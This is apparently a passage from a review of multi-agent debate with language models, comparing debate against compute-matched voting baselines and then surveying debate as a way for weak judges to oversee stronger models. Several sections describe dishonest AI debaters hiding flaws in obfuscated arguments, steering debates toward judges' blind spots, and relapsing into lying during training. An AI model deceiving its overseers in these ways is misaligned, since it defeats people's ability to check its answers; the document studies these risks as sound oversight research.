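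Their other caveat applies to every formal checker. Lean verifies the theorem as written, so someone has to translate the question into that theorem correctly. In the coat problem, a careless translator might calculate the 20 per cent reduction from the original price instead of the raised one. The equation would then be x × (1 + 0.2 − 0.2) = 96, and Lean would accept a valid proof that the coat cost £96. HOA's procedure for physics problems therefore has a reviewer check formal statements before any proof is attempted and reject those that omit a physical law or assume the answer.

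Program tests are reliable only for the inputs tried. Rerunning a test on an ordinary program gives the same result, so only new inputs can expose a wrong program that has passed. Contests such as the IOI therefore grade programs on cases the contestants have not seen, and a builder can do the same by hiding some tests from the generator.

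## Testing the system against a single model with the same budget

HOA solved more olympiad problems than the same models did alone, but it also used more computation, so criticism may explain only part of its gain. A system that runs K generators for T rounds makes about K × T model calls, while a single-pass answer takes one. To find out whether criticism improved accuracy, a builder has to compare the system with a single model given the same number of calls.

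### The baselines

| Baseline | Other explanation for a higher score that it tests |
|---|---|
| Single-pass answer, with the best available prompt | A better prompt |
| One longer answer | More reasoning |
| Self-consistency at equal tokens | More samples and a vote |
| The best single member, given the whole budget | A strong model in the mixture |
| A vote among the same mixture of models | Variety among the models, without any exchange |

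The last two matter only when the generators are different models. A vote cannot combine essays or programs. For these, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) recommends a baseline in which one extra call reads all the independent samples and writes or picks the final answer.

A comparison can match reasoning tokens, total tokens read and written, money, time, independent samples, or calls to tools. No test can equalise all six, so *PACE* has the builder choose which to match before looking at results. Under its rule, a debate counts as beating a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resource. If a baseline does as well as the debate while using no more of that resource than the debate did, the debate has shown no gain. Any other result is inconclusive.

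The equal-token number of samples comes from counting what the generators read. Suppose a question takes q tokens and an answer ℓ tokens, and that in every round after the first, each generator rereads the question and its peers' latest answers. The debate then costs as much as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent samples, where r = ℓ / (q + ℓ). With three generators, three rounds, a 200-token question and 600-token answers, r is 0.75 and the debate costs as many tokens as 18 samples. Nine samples would match only the number of calls. If a token read costs a fifth as much as a token written, about 11 samples would match the price.

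### How comparisons mislead

Unequal budgets are the most common problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a repeated-sampling baseline. In 53 of them, the system had no advantage over that baseline.

Equal token limits do not guarantee equal token use either. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed every method to write up to 960 tokens per question. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a median of 26 tokens for a three-sample vote and 518 for a debate.

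Debate can also appear to help when its prompts are tuned and the single model's prompt is not. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3 per cent on general exam questions when given only the question, and 80.7 per cent when also told to think step by step. The paper also tested five debate methods with this model on nine benchmarks, which gives 45 comparisons against each prompt. Debate beat the question-only prompt in 34 of them but, by the published averages, beat the step-by-step prompt in only five.

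A badly configured vote can mislead in the same way. On school mathematics, Hu and colleagues found that Ministral-3-8B scored 90.7 per cent with a single answer, 79.3 with debate and 74.7 with a three-sample vote. They suspect that the sampling temperature was too high for arithmetic. A builder who compared debate only with the vote would have seen debate score higher and missed the problem.

Technical limits can lower either side's score. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) first found that debate trailed a vote by 1.84 points. Some transcripts had filled the models' context windows (the text a model can handle at once), leaving no room for a final answer, and the grader counted the empty replies as wrong. When they reran those debates with a larger window, the gap was 0.06 points. On their hardest questions, a limit on answer length had lowered the vote's score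 and made debate look better by comparison.

Saturated benchmarks hide differences, since a method cannot repair answers that are already right. Small samples have the opposite effect and make chance differences look real. When two methods answer the same N questions, only those that exactly one method gets right affect the comparison. If the system gains some questions and loses others relative to the baseline, then

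difference = (gained − lost) / N, with a standard error of about √(gained + lost) / N.

In Hu and colleagues' test on 300 MuSiQue questions with Llama, debate correctly answered 47 questions that the vote got wrong, but missed 37 that the vote got right. Debate therefore led by 3.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −3 to +9. If the two methods' results differed as often in a larger test, it would need about 2,400 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of three points.

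### Debate against simpler methods

Smit and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Be Going MAD?* that debate did not reliably outperform other ways of combining several answers. They tested mostly on medical questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that debate beat repeated sampling in only 21 per cent of their comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues widened the test to four models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each debate used about six calls. Du and colleagues' method was significantly better than one step-by-step answer in 13.9 per cent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and significantly worse in 41.7 per cent. Liang and colleagues' method, which assigns a debater to disagree, was never significantly better and was significantly worse in 77.8 per cent. Self-consistency was even harder to beat than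 the single answer.

Ferreira and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. They compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a baseline vote among nine independent samples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with 100 questions per set.

| Questions | Single answer | Debate | Vote among nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
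| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| General knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three sets with room for improvement. Against a vote over nine samples, it was level on three sets and 2.3 points behind on common sense. Both methods generated nine answers, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because the copies of the model kept rereading each other's answers. With the same token budget, the vote could have used more than nine samples, yet debate had no measurable advantage even over nine.

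Voting on extra samples improved accuracy at least as much as debate did. In ten teams of different models, debate raised accuracy from 84.6 per cent for the first answers to 87.2 per cent after one exchange, but accuracy then stayed flat through the fifth round. A generator's answer changed from wrong to right in 7.6 per cent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 per cent.

Ferreira and colleagues also gave the copies distinct personas, which lowered accuracy. To test whether variety caused the drop, they compared sets of three personas that ranged from near-duplicates to very different. The near-duplicates lowered accuracy the most, by 7.3 points on common sense, so the harm seems to come from the personas themselves rather than their variety.

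### Whether mixing models rescues debate

Zhang and colleagues tested a more promising change, in which each call uses a model chosen at random from several instead of the same model throughout. This improved every debate method they tried. However, mixing models can also improve a vote without debate, so the gain does not show that the debate itself helped.

Ferreira and colleagues took 80 teams of three different models and compared a three-round debate with a vote among nine independent samples, three from each model. Debate scored an average of 1.04 points lower (interval 0.52 to 1.61), and 0.93 points lower on a second set of questions. Mixed teams overturned a wrong first majority 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical copies, but this advantage was not enough for debate to beat the vote.

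Mixing models still had practical value. In 19 combinations of team and question set, a debating team of weak or middling models beat a single answer from its best member by at least ten points. In those cases, debate gained an average of 13.5 points and the matching vote gained 16.4. A builder with access only to small models could therefore get most of this benefit by voting on their answers without a debate.

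### One model with the same number of thinking tokens

A single model can divide its budget among short attempts and take a vote, or spend it all on one long attempt. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* compared these uses of the budget on MuSiQue and a similar question set, FRAMES. The debate participants shared a fixed number of thinking tokens, while the single model received all of them. In a "longer" version, the single model was also prompted to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering.

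The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for Qwen3-30B, a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Single model, longer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 42.0 |

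Debate leads only at 100 tokens, a budget too small for useful reasoning. The paper reports that with larger budgets, a single model was either the best system or statistically tied with it. The comparison does not include a majority vote, because a judge picked the answer from the ensemble of independent workers.

The paper also tested a *sequential* system, in which workers solve successive steps and pass on their results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the single model correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential system got wrong, while the sequential system correctly answered 72 that the single model got wrong. The sequential system did worse even though it produced about 530 tokens of visible reasoning per question, twice as many as the single model. Neither used its full allowance.

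The theoretical argument is that messages written from a shared text cannot contain information about the answer that the text lacks, so a perfect reader of the text would gain nothing from them. A real model can still gain, because it may overlook or misread something that a peer can point out. Only experiments can show which method helps a real model more.

### When reading leaves less room to reason

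Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, developed a theory for cases in which one fixed token window must hold both what a generator reads and what it writes. With n generators, each has room to write

window − question − overhead − (n − 1) × length of a peer's message.

Suppose the window holds 2,500 tokens, of which the question takes 128, the overhead 64 and each message from another generator 320. With seven generators, each has 388 tokens left, but with eight, each has 68. According to the curve that Nguyen and colleagues fitted for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, a generator is right about 83 per cent of the time with 388 tokens and almost never with 68, so adding an eighth generator would make the debate fail.

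In this theory, reading messages helps only if it raises the accuracy a generator could reach with unlimited room by enough to outweigh the accuracy lost to having less room. Suppose a generator could reach 80 per cent with unlimited room, but reading leaves it only enough room to achieve nine tenths of its potential. Its accuracy falls to 72 per cent, so the messages would have to raise its potential to about 89 per cent to bring its accuracy back to 80 per cent.

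The theory assumes that the generators are identical, that every pair's errors correlate equally, and that this correlation does not change with the size of the group or the window. It predicts the score from voting on the first answers, before any revision. In the experiments, one round of revision raised that score by between 0 and 6.7 points.

Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets, with seven context window sizes and groups of two to eight, making 980 settings in total. Self-consistency scored at least as high as debate in 93 per cent of them. It was significantly better in 57 per cent and debate in 0.5 per cent, while the remaining differences were not significant. Self-consistency's lead averaged 42 points with a 1,200-token window but less than one point with 6,000 tokens, so the 93 per cent figure depends on how many small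 windows the experiment included. Current models have far larger windows, so the theory matters mainly when a builder limits the tokens per call or the models write at great length.

### Results that favour debate

Some matched comparisons favour debate. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 thinking tokens, debate scored 47.0 per cent and a single model 41.9. The longer single-model prompt reached 45.5, so much of debate's lead may have come from getting Gemini to use more of its allowance. Debate beat the longer prompt by 1.2 to 3.0 points at four of the five allowances from 500 to 10,000 tokens.

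*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) reports a larger advantage for debate with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On medical questions, debate scored 81.9 per cent using 4,034 tokens per question, and a vote among five samples scored 77.3 per cent using 3,482. On school science questions with images, debate scored 89.4 per cent with about 3,000 fewer tokens than the vote, which scored 86.2. The paper gives a default temperature of zero and no other setting for the vote, so the five samples may have been nearly identical.

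Zhao and colleagues, whose debates beat self-consistency by a small margin, avoided this problem by sampling both plain debate and self-consistency at a temperature of 0.7. But they matched the number of calls instead of tokens, and the debate prompts also included the peers' responses.

Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, compared methods across a range of compute budgets and also concluded in favour of debate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each agent in that study had its own context, so peers' messages did not take space from a shared window. Their theory predicts that agents in this setup lose no room to reason, but that debate will lead only if the messages improve the generators' answers. They found no consistent improvement of that kind in their own models.

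A multi-agent system can also do better when a single model has trouble reading the source. In the multi-hop study, a single Qwen3-30B model beat the sequential system when 30 per cent of the context was replaced with random words, but lost to it when 70 per cent was replaced. Breaking the task into steps may have helped the system separate useful text from noise. The study did not run this test on debate.

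Tools can add information that the generators lack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the AgentVerse system scored 85.6 per cent on a set of programming problems, compared with 78.1 per cent for a single step-by-step answer. But AgentVerse ran the programs and evaluated the results, so the fair baseline is a single model that can also run its code.

The same applies when each agent holds different evidence. If three agents each see one coin and must say whether the number of heads is odd, they have to communicate, but a single model that saw all three coins could answer without debate. In *PACE*'s test of split evidence, debate beat a set of independent samples that used less compute, but it scored below random guessing among the four options, so agents that together hold the necessary facts may still fail to combine them.

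The favourable results could thus be due to harder questions, more thinking, better access to evidence, or a weak vote. No experiment has varied all of these separately.

### Debating only some questions

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could use it selectively, as iMAD does with a small classifier. The model first answers the question, argues for an alternative, and states its confidence in both. The classifier then uses 41 features of this text, such as hedging words and sentence complexity, to decide whether to start a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on two question sets that they did not use in the tests.

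iMAD used 57 to 70 per cent fewer tokens than debating every question across six question sets. Its accuracy was within 1.4 points of full debate on five of them. On the sixth, school mathematics, iMAD scored 84.8 per cent and full debate 76.4. Full debate corrected 19.1 per cent of all the mathematics answers but turned 14.0 per cent from right to wrong. iMAD debated only about 22 per cent of the mathematics questions, correcting 16.2 per cent of all answers and turning 2.7 per cent from right to wrong.

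That result may not carry over to other settings. The single answer was right on only 71.3 per cent of these easy problems, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored 93.6 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' test. Fan and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, and if this cut off many answers, the classifier may have been detecting unfinished ones. Its training labels also recorded only whether the first answer was right, not whether a debate would correct it.

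Hu and colleagues tried disagreement among three independent samples as a simpler signal. The table shows their results on 300 MuSiQue questions when they replaced the vote with a debate.

| Three samples | Llama-3.1-8B: questions | Repaired | Spoiled | Ministral-3-8B: questions | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 | 98 | 5 | 8 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 | 109 | 8 | 16 |
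| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 | 93 | 14 | 9 |

Debating only when all three samples differ raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the better fixed method with Llama and by 1.7 with Ministral. Neither gain was statistically significant. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe but not where it is useful, because 31 of Llama's 47 repairs came on questions where at least two samples agreed. (The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but its table shows that only 17 were.)

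Calling debate "safe" when all three samples differed needs qualification, because the vote was right on only 16 to 19 per cent of those questions. Debate therefore had few right answers to overturn, and with Ministral it overturned about half of them.

Choosing perfectly between the vote and the debate on each question would have gained 12.3 points with Llama and 9.0 with Ministral. Not all of that gain is attainable, because even two runs of the same method get slightly different questions right by chance. Hu and colleagues also asked Llama to say why each unanimous answer might be wrong, then decide whether to keep it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right, so its decisions could not show which questions needed a debate.

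### Which models the evidence covers

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. The strongest model in a matched debate comparison was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and none of the debate comparisons included a flagship model from 2026.

Stronger models may change the results in either direction. A stronger critic may find errors that more samples would only repeat, but a stronger generator also leaves fewer errors to repair. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefits of multi-agent systems at equal computation shrank, and sometimes reversed, as the underlying model improved. By contrast, Llama-4-Scout, the largest model that Ferreira and colleagues tested, scored higher with persona debates than with a matched vote, both on general knowledge (87 per cent to 83) and on common sense (91 to 89). Those leads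 are weak evidence because each set had only 100 questions.

### A test to follow

1. Collect questions like those the system will face, and check the answer key. Leave out any set on which a single-pass answer is already nearly perfect. Reserve some questions for tuning and keep at least 1,000 for the test.
2. Before running the test, choose the resource to match and the smallest gain that would justify the system's cost.
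3. Tune every method equally. If the system gets ten attempts at a better prompt or temperature, each baseline gets ten too.
4. Measure the system's token use on the tuning questions and calculate how many independent samples cost the same. Round up, so that the baseline has at least as much to spend.
5. Run every method on the same test questions. Record tokens read and written, cost, time and tool calls, and save every answer, including those given before any exchange.
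6. Look for empty or unfinished replies. If a limit caused them, raise it for every method and run the test again. Grade all the answers by the same rule and check a sample by hand.
7. Count the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Do this once against the vote on the system's own first answers, and again against the equal-token vote.
8. Calculate the differences and their intervals, then repeat the runs with new random seeds to see how much the results vary.

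Step 7 needs both counts because they measure different things. The table shows an invented test in which the system answers 745 of 1,000 questions correctly.

| Compared with | Baseline right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on its own first answers | 720 | 60 | 35 | +2.5 | 0.6 to 4.4 |
| Vote at equal tokens | 740 | 50 | 45 | +0.5 | −1.4 to 2.4 |

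The exchange improved on the system's first answers, but using the same number of tokens for more samples would have produced almost the same gain. If the builder had required a gain of at least three points in step 2, the second interval would rule out a gain that large.

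## Debate before a weaker judge: the game and its theory

The tests in the last section all relied on an answer key. Judged debate is meant for questions that have none, where the judge can't work out the answer but still has to decide which model is right.

An amateur Go player cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game from that position and count the points. Irving and colleagues proposed judging arguments in the same way.

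### The rules

In the game described earlier, both debaters may state the same answer, and they make short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge picks the debater who said the most useful true things. The game is *zero-sum* (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from letting a mistake pass.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument instead of fully comparing the two places, and a debater who abandons it, say by switching to Hawaii, loses. The line is also evidence about the arguments not made, because a strong opponent who had a better objection would have used it.

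Irving and colleagues say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the setting and has to be tested. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A small neural network that saw six random pixels recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. An honest debater and a liar then chose the pixels instead. Making the liar commit to an answer mattered a good deal, because the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance and 74.4 per cent when any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar.

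### From a long calculation to one line

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but does not want to test a hundred. Alice must split her count between two halves of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on.

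| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 + 11 | 15 + 10 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 + 5 | 6 + 4 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 2 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |

After six splits, Alice is claiming that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. A range of a billion numbers would need only about 30 splits. If Alice had told the truth, every count would have been right, whichever half Bob chose at each split.

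Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to generalise this example, which is adapted from theirs. They model the judge as a procedure that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This judge can settle problems in P alone, and problems in NP if one debater supplies solutions. If a second debater can reply, the judge can settle whether some claim survives every possible reply. Each further turn lets the judge settle questions with one more layer of claim or reply.

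If the debaters play perfectly and the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in *PSPACE*. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include counting the primes up to a number hundreds of digits long and finding the best move in a version of Go that limits the number of turns.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs. Bob needed computing power in the example because he had to count the primes himself to know which half was wrong. Simulations with random steps are also a problem, because a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the overall result is very unlikely.

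### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that a judge must inspect. In their main construction, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob means, then that step's result and its two inputs. For a calculation of s steps, this takes

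log₂(s) + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The judge cannot do much better. Someone who reads ℓ bits, choosing each in the light of the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^ℓ different places. An answer that depends on every bit of a million-bit input therefore needs about 20.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries suffice for an input of that size, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum, and their formula gives 43 for a calculation of a trillion steps. Both numbers are tiny, though they count only the bits read, not the effort of understanding them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether the result holds for debaters with realistic computing power.

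### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people before human judges, and rule changes that fixed several weaknesses in the original game. For example, dishonest debaters had exploited ambiguous wording, so the new rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the debater made the ambiguous statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't reinterpret the statement to fit later arguments.

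They found no fix for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number known not to be prime but extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of those statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which, round after round, could factor the number, so the honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and in both cases nearly every step the judge inspects will be correct.

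Barnes and Christiano expect that a judge could learn to distrust this trick, since factoring is known to be hard. They were more worried by the physics questions they studied, where they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones. To do this, a debater picks many plausible subclaims that would support the answer, each with about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such subclaims are all true only about once in a thousand times, so the debater has almost certainly included a false premise without knowing which one it is.

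Random checks help only if flaws are common. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a random check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If the conclusion can be false only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, 22 random checks have a 90 per cent chance of finding a flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small or robust in this way, and that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

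### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then go through all the steps in about the time Alice took to write them, and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes.

For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T × log T and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. The protocol is *doubly efficient* because both the honest debater and the judge work quickly.

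Those guarantees apply when people always give the same answer to the same question. A second version of the game allows people to disagree. Suppose Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because its method is flawed. She must state how likely a person is to agree with that decision, say 75 per cent. If Bob disputes this figure, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if close to 75 per cent of them agree with her.

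Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K × ε. The number of human judgements grows with K². If K is as large as T, which is possible when every step matters, the judge would do better to check every step. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, which is impractical, though a tighter proof might lower that number.

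The larger limitation is that a written argument must exist. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument a person can check may be far too long to produce, even when the version an AI can check is short. Debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

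*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the second debater has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each one is true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. Alice earns more the further Bob's probability is from the truth, but loses if she names the wrong direction.

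Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, says 90 per cent is too low and sends it straight to the judge, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw from Bob does not help her if she cannot locate it either.

The same rule makes the debate harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can attack a sound argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. The protocol therefore rewards only arguments that can withstand small doubts. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. The table gives the smallest ρ for three arguments with 99 parts.

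| Argument | Parts that must fail to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies agree, 66 of them in favour | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 studies agree, 50 of them in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| A proof that needs all 99 steps | 1 of 99 | 99 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable way to divide the problem. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can win on average with comparable computing effort, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. Without stability, the protocol may reject true conclusions but still does not reward false ones.

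"Comparable" is meant in a technical sense here, since the bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which exceeds a billion when q is ten. The method also saves much work over checking everything only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. The worst case is a proof that needs every step, so the method suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence.

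The July 2026 version acknowledges that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Three researchers who found and fixed the error are now coauthors.

### Testing whether an argument is too delicate

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since proposed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

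If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her and her conclusion is false, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A claim picked at random from the 66 therefore has at least a one in four chance of being false. If each study's reliability rests on 99 further claims in the same way, and each of those on 99 more, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom on each attempt. About 190 attempts give him a 95 per cent chance of catching her, although there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If only 50 studies support Alice, Bob wins immediately by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to error.

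This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the estimator in the 2025 protocol wins only on average across many questions. Each debater's honest strategy also works whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they do not test it in their paper.

They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which debaters can query but whose inner workings they cannot use. Under this assumption, any protocol for fragile arguments needs far more queries than one for robust arguments of the same depth. The limit that Barnes and Christiano suspected therefore extends beyond their own rules.

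### Judges with blind spots

All these guarantees depend on the judge getting the last question right, and debate gives a liar some control over which question that is. Many people would wrongly guess that 91 is prime. If the judge would too, Alice can defend her false count by including 91 as the extra prime, and Bob's correct play will lead the debate to 91, where the judge will side with Alice. The 2023 protocol allows for raters who disagree at random, but leaves open what happens when they are consistently wrong about some questions.

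According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

Shared errors do more harm in a jury than in a vote among generators, because a debater can seek them out. Suppose each of five jurors misjudges 20 per cent of the claims that could end a debate. If all five misjudge the same claims, a debater trained to win will learn to steer the debate towards them. If no claim fools more than two jurors, the majority is always right, so the debater can't exploit their errors.

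Five copies of one model are likely to make many of the same errors when they judge as a panel. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting improved the verdicts of human panels, but no arrangement they tested significantly improved panels of language models.

### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched one in which training by debate helps make a system honest. Elasky and colleagues summarise this safety case as depending on a trusted reward signal and on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. The table compares these premises with the theory.

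| Premise | What theorems cover | What only experiments can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The debate gives a reward that developers can trust | Honest debaters can win if the final judgement is reliable | Whether real judges are reliable enough |
| Training converges on good play | Good play leads to right answers on all or most questions, under each protocol's conditions | Whether training reaches such play and stays there |
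| Training explores enough strategies | Winning strategies exist | Whether a model ever tries them |
| Obfuscated arguments do not defeat honesty | They do not pay under the 2025 and 2026 protocols | Whether important questions have stable arguments that models can find |

Training might not converge on honesty even if honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then one starts lying again and wins.

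Prover-estimator debate offers a partial check on training. If the prover cannot find stable arguments that it understands, its average reward against a good estimator should fall below a known threshold, so developers would see that training had failed. A high reward is harder to interpret, because a poorly trained estimator would also let a dishonest prover score well.

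## Debate before a weaker judge: the experiments

The theorems in the previous section assume that debaters argue well and that the judge gets the last question right. Experiments test these assumptions with real judges. Researchers pick questions whose answers they know, keep those answers from the judge, and compare its verdicts after a debate with those after a simpler procedure. The measured benefit of debate depends a great deal on which simpler procedure they use.

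### Consultancy as the baseline

The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. It stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates a model's output without hearing objections.

In many experiments, the researchers assign the consultant a right answer in half the sessions and a wrong one in the other half. This weakens the baseline, because a judge who believes everything the consultant says is then right 50 per cent of the time, however much the consultant knows. In *open consultancy*, which Roger described in 2024, the consultant chooses its own answer. If it chooses correctly 85 per cent of the time, the same trusting judge is right equally often. A debate with 75 per cent accuracy would beat the first baseline by 25 percentage points and lose to the second by 10. But accuracy alone doesn't show that the trusting judge in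 open consultancy also accepts every wrong answer the consultant gives.

Assigning a position may also change how well a model argues for it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They kept the 145 questions on which rewording did not change any model's answer, then staged debates with a weaker model as judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the position they had already given. Yet when another model compared arguments in pairs, it rated arguments against the debater's own position higher, especially for clarity and relevance. Debaters tended to pick the side that suited the judge when they were given a description of the judge and a choice of side.

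These questions have no right answers, so the study cannot show whether debate leads judges to the truth. It suggests that a debater told to defend a falsehood is easier to beat than a model that arrived at it by itself. The judge also favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns, so in the two largest experiments described below, both debaters write their speeches for each round at the same time.

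### Texts hidden from the judge

Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues showed the text to the debaters but not the judges, and debate worked better than consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in the same setting and found that debate improved the accuracy of both human judges and weaker models. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further.

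According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, so some of that advantage probably comes from retrieving evidence. A debater who has the text can show the passage that settles the question to a judge who couldn't otherwise find it.

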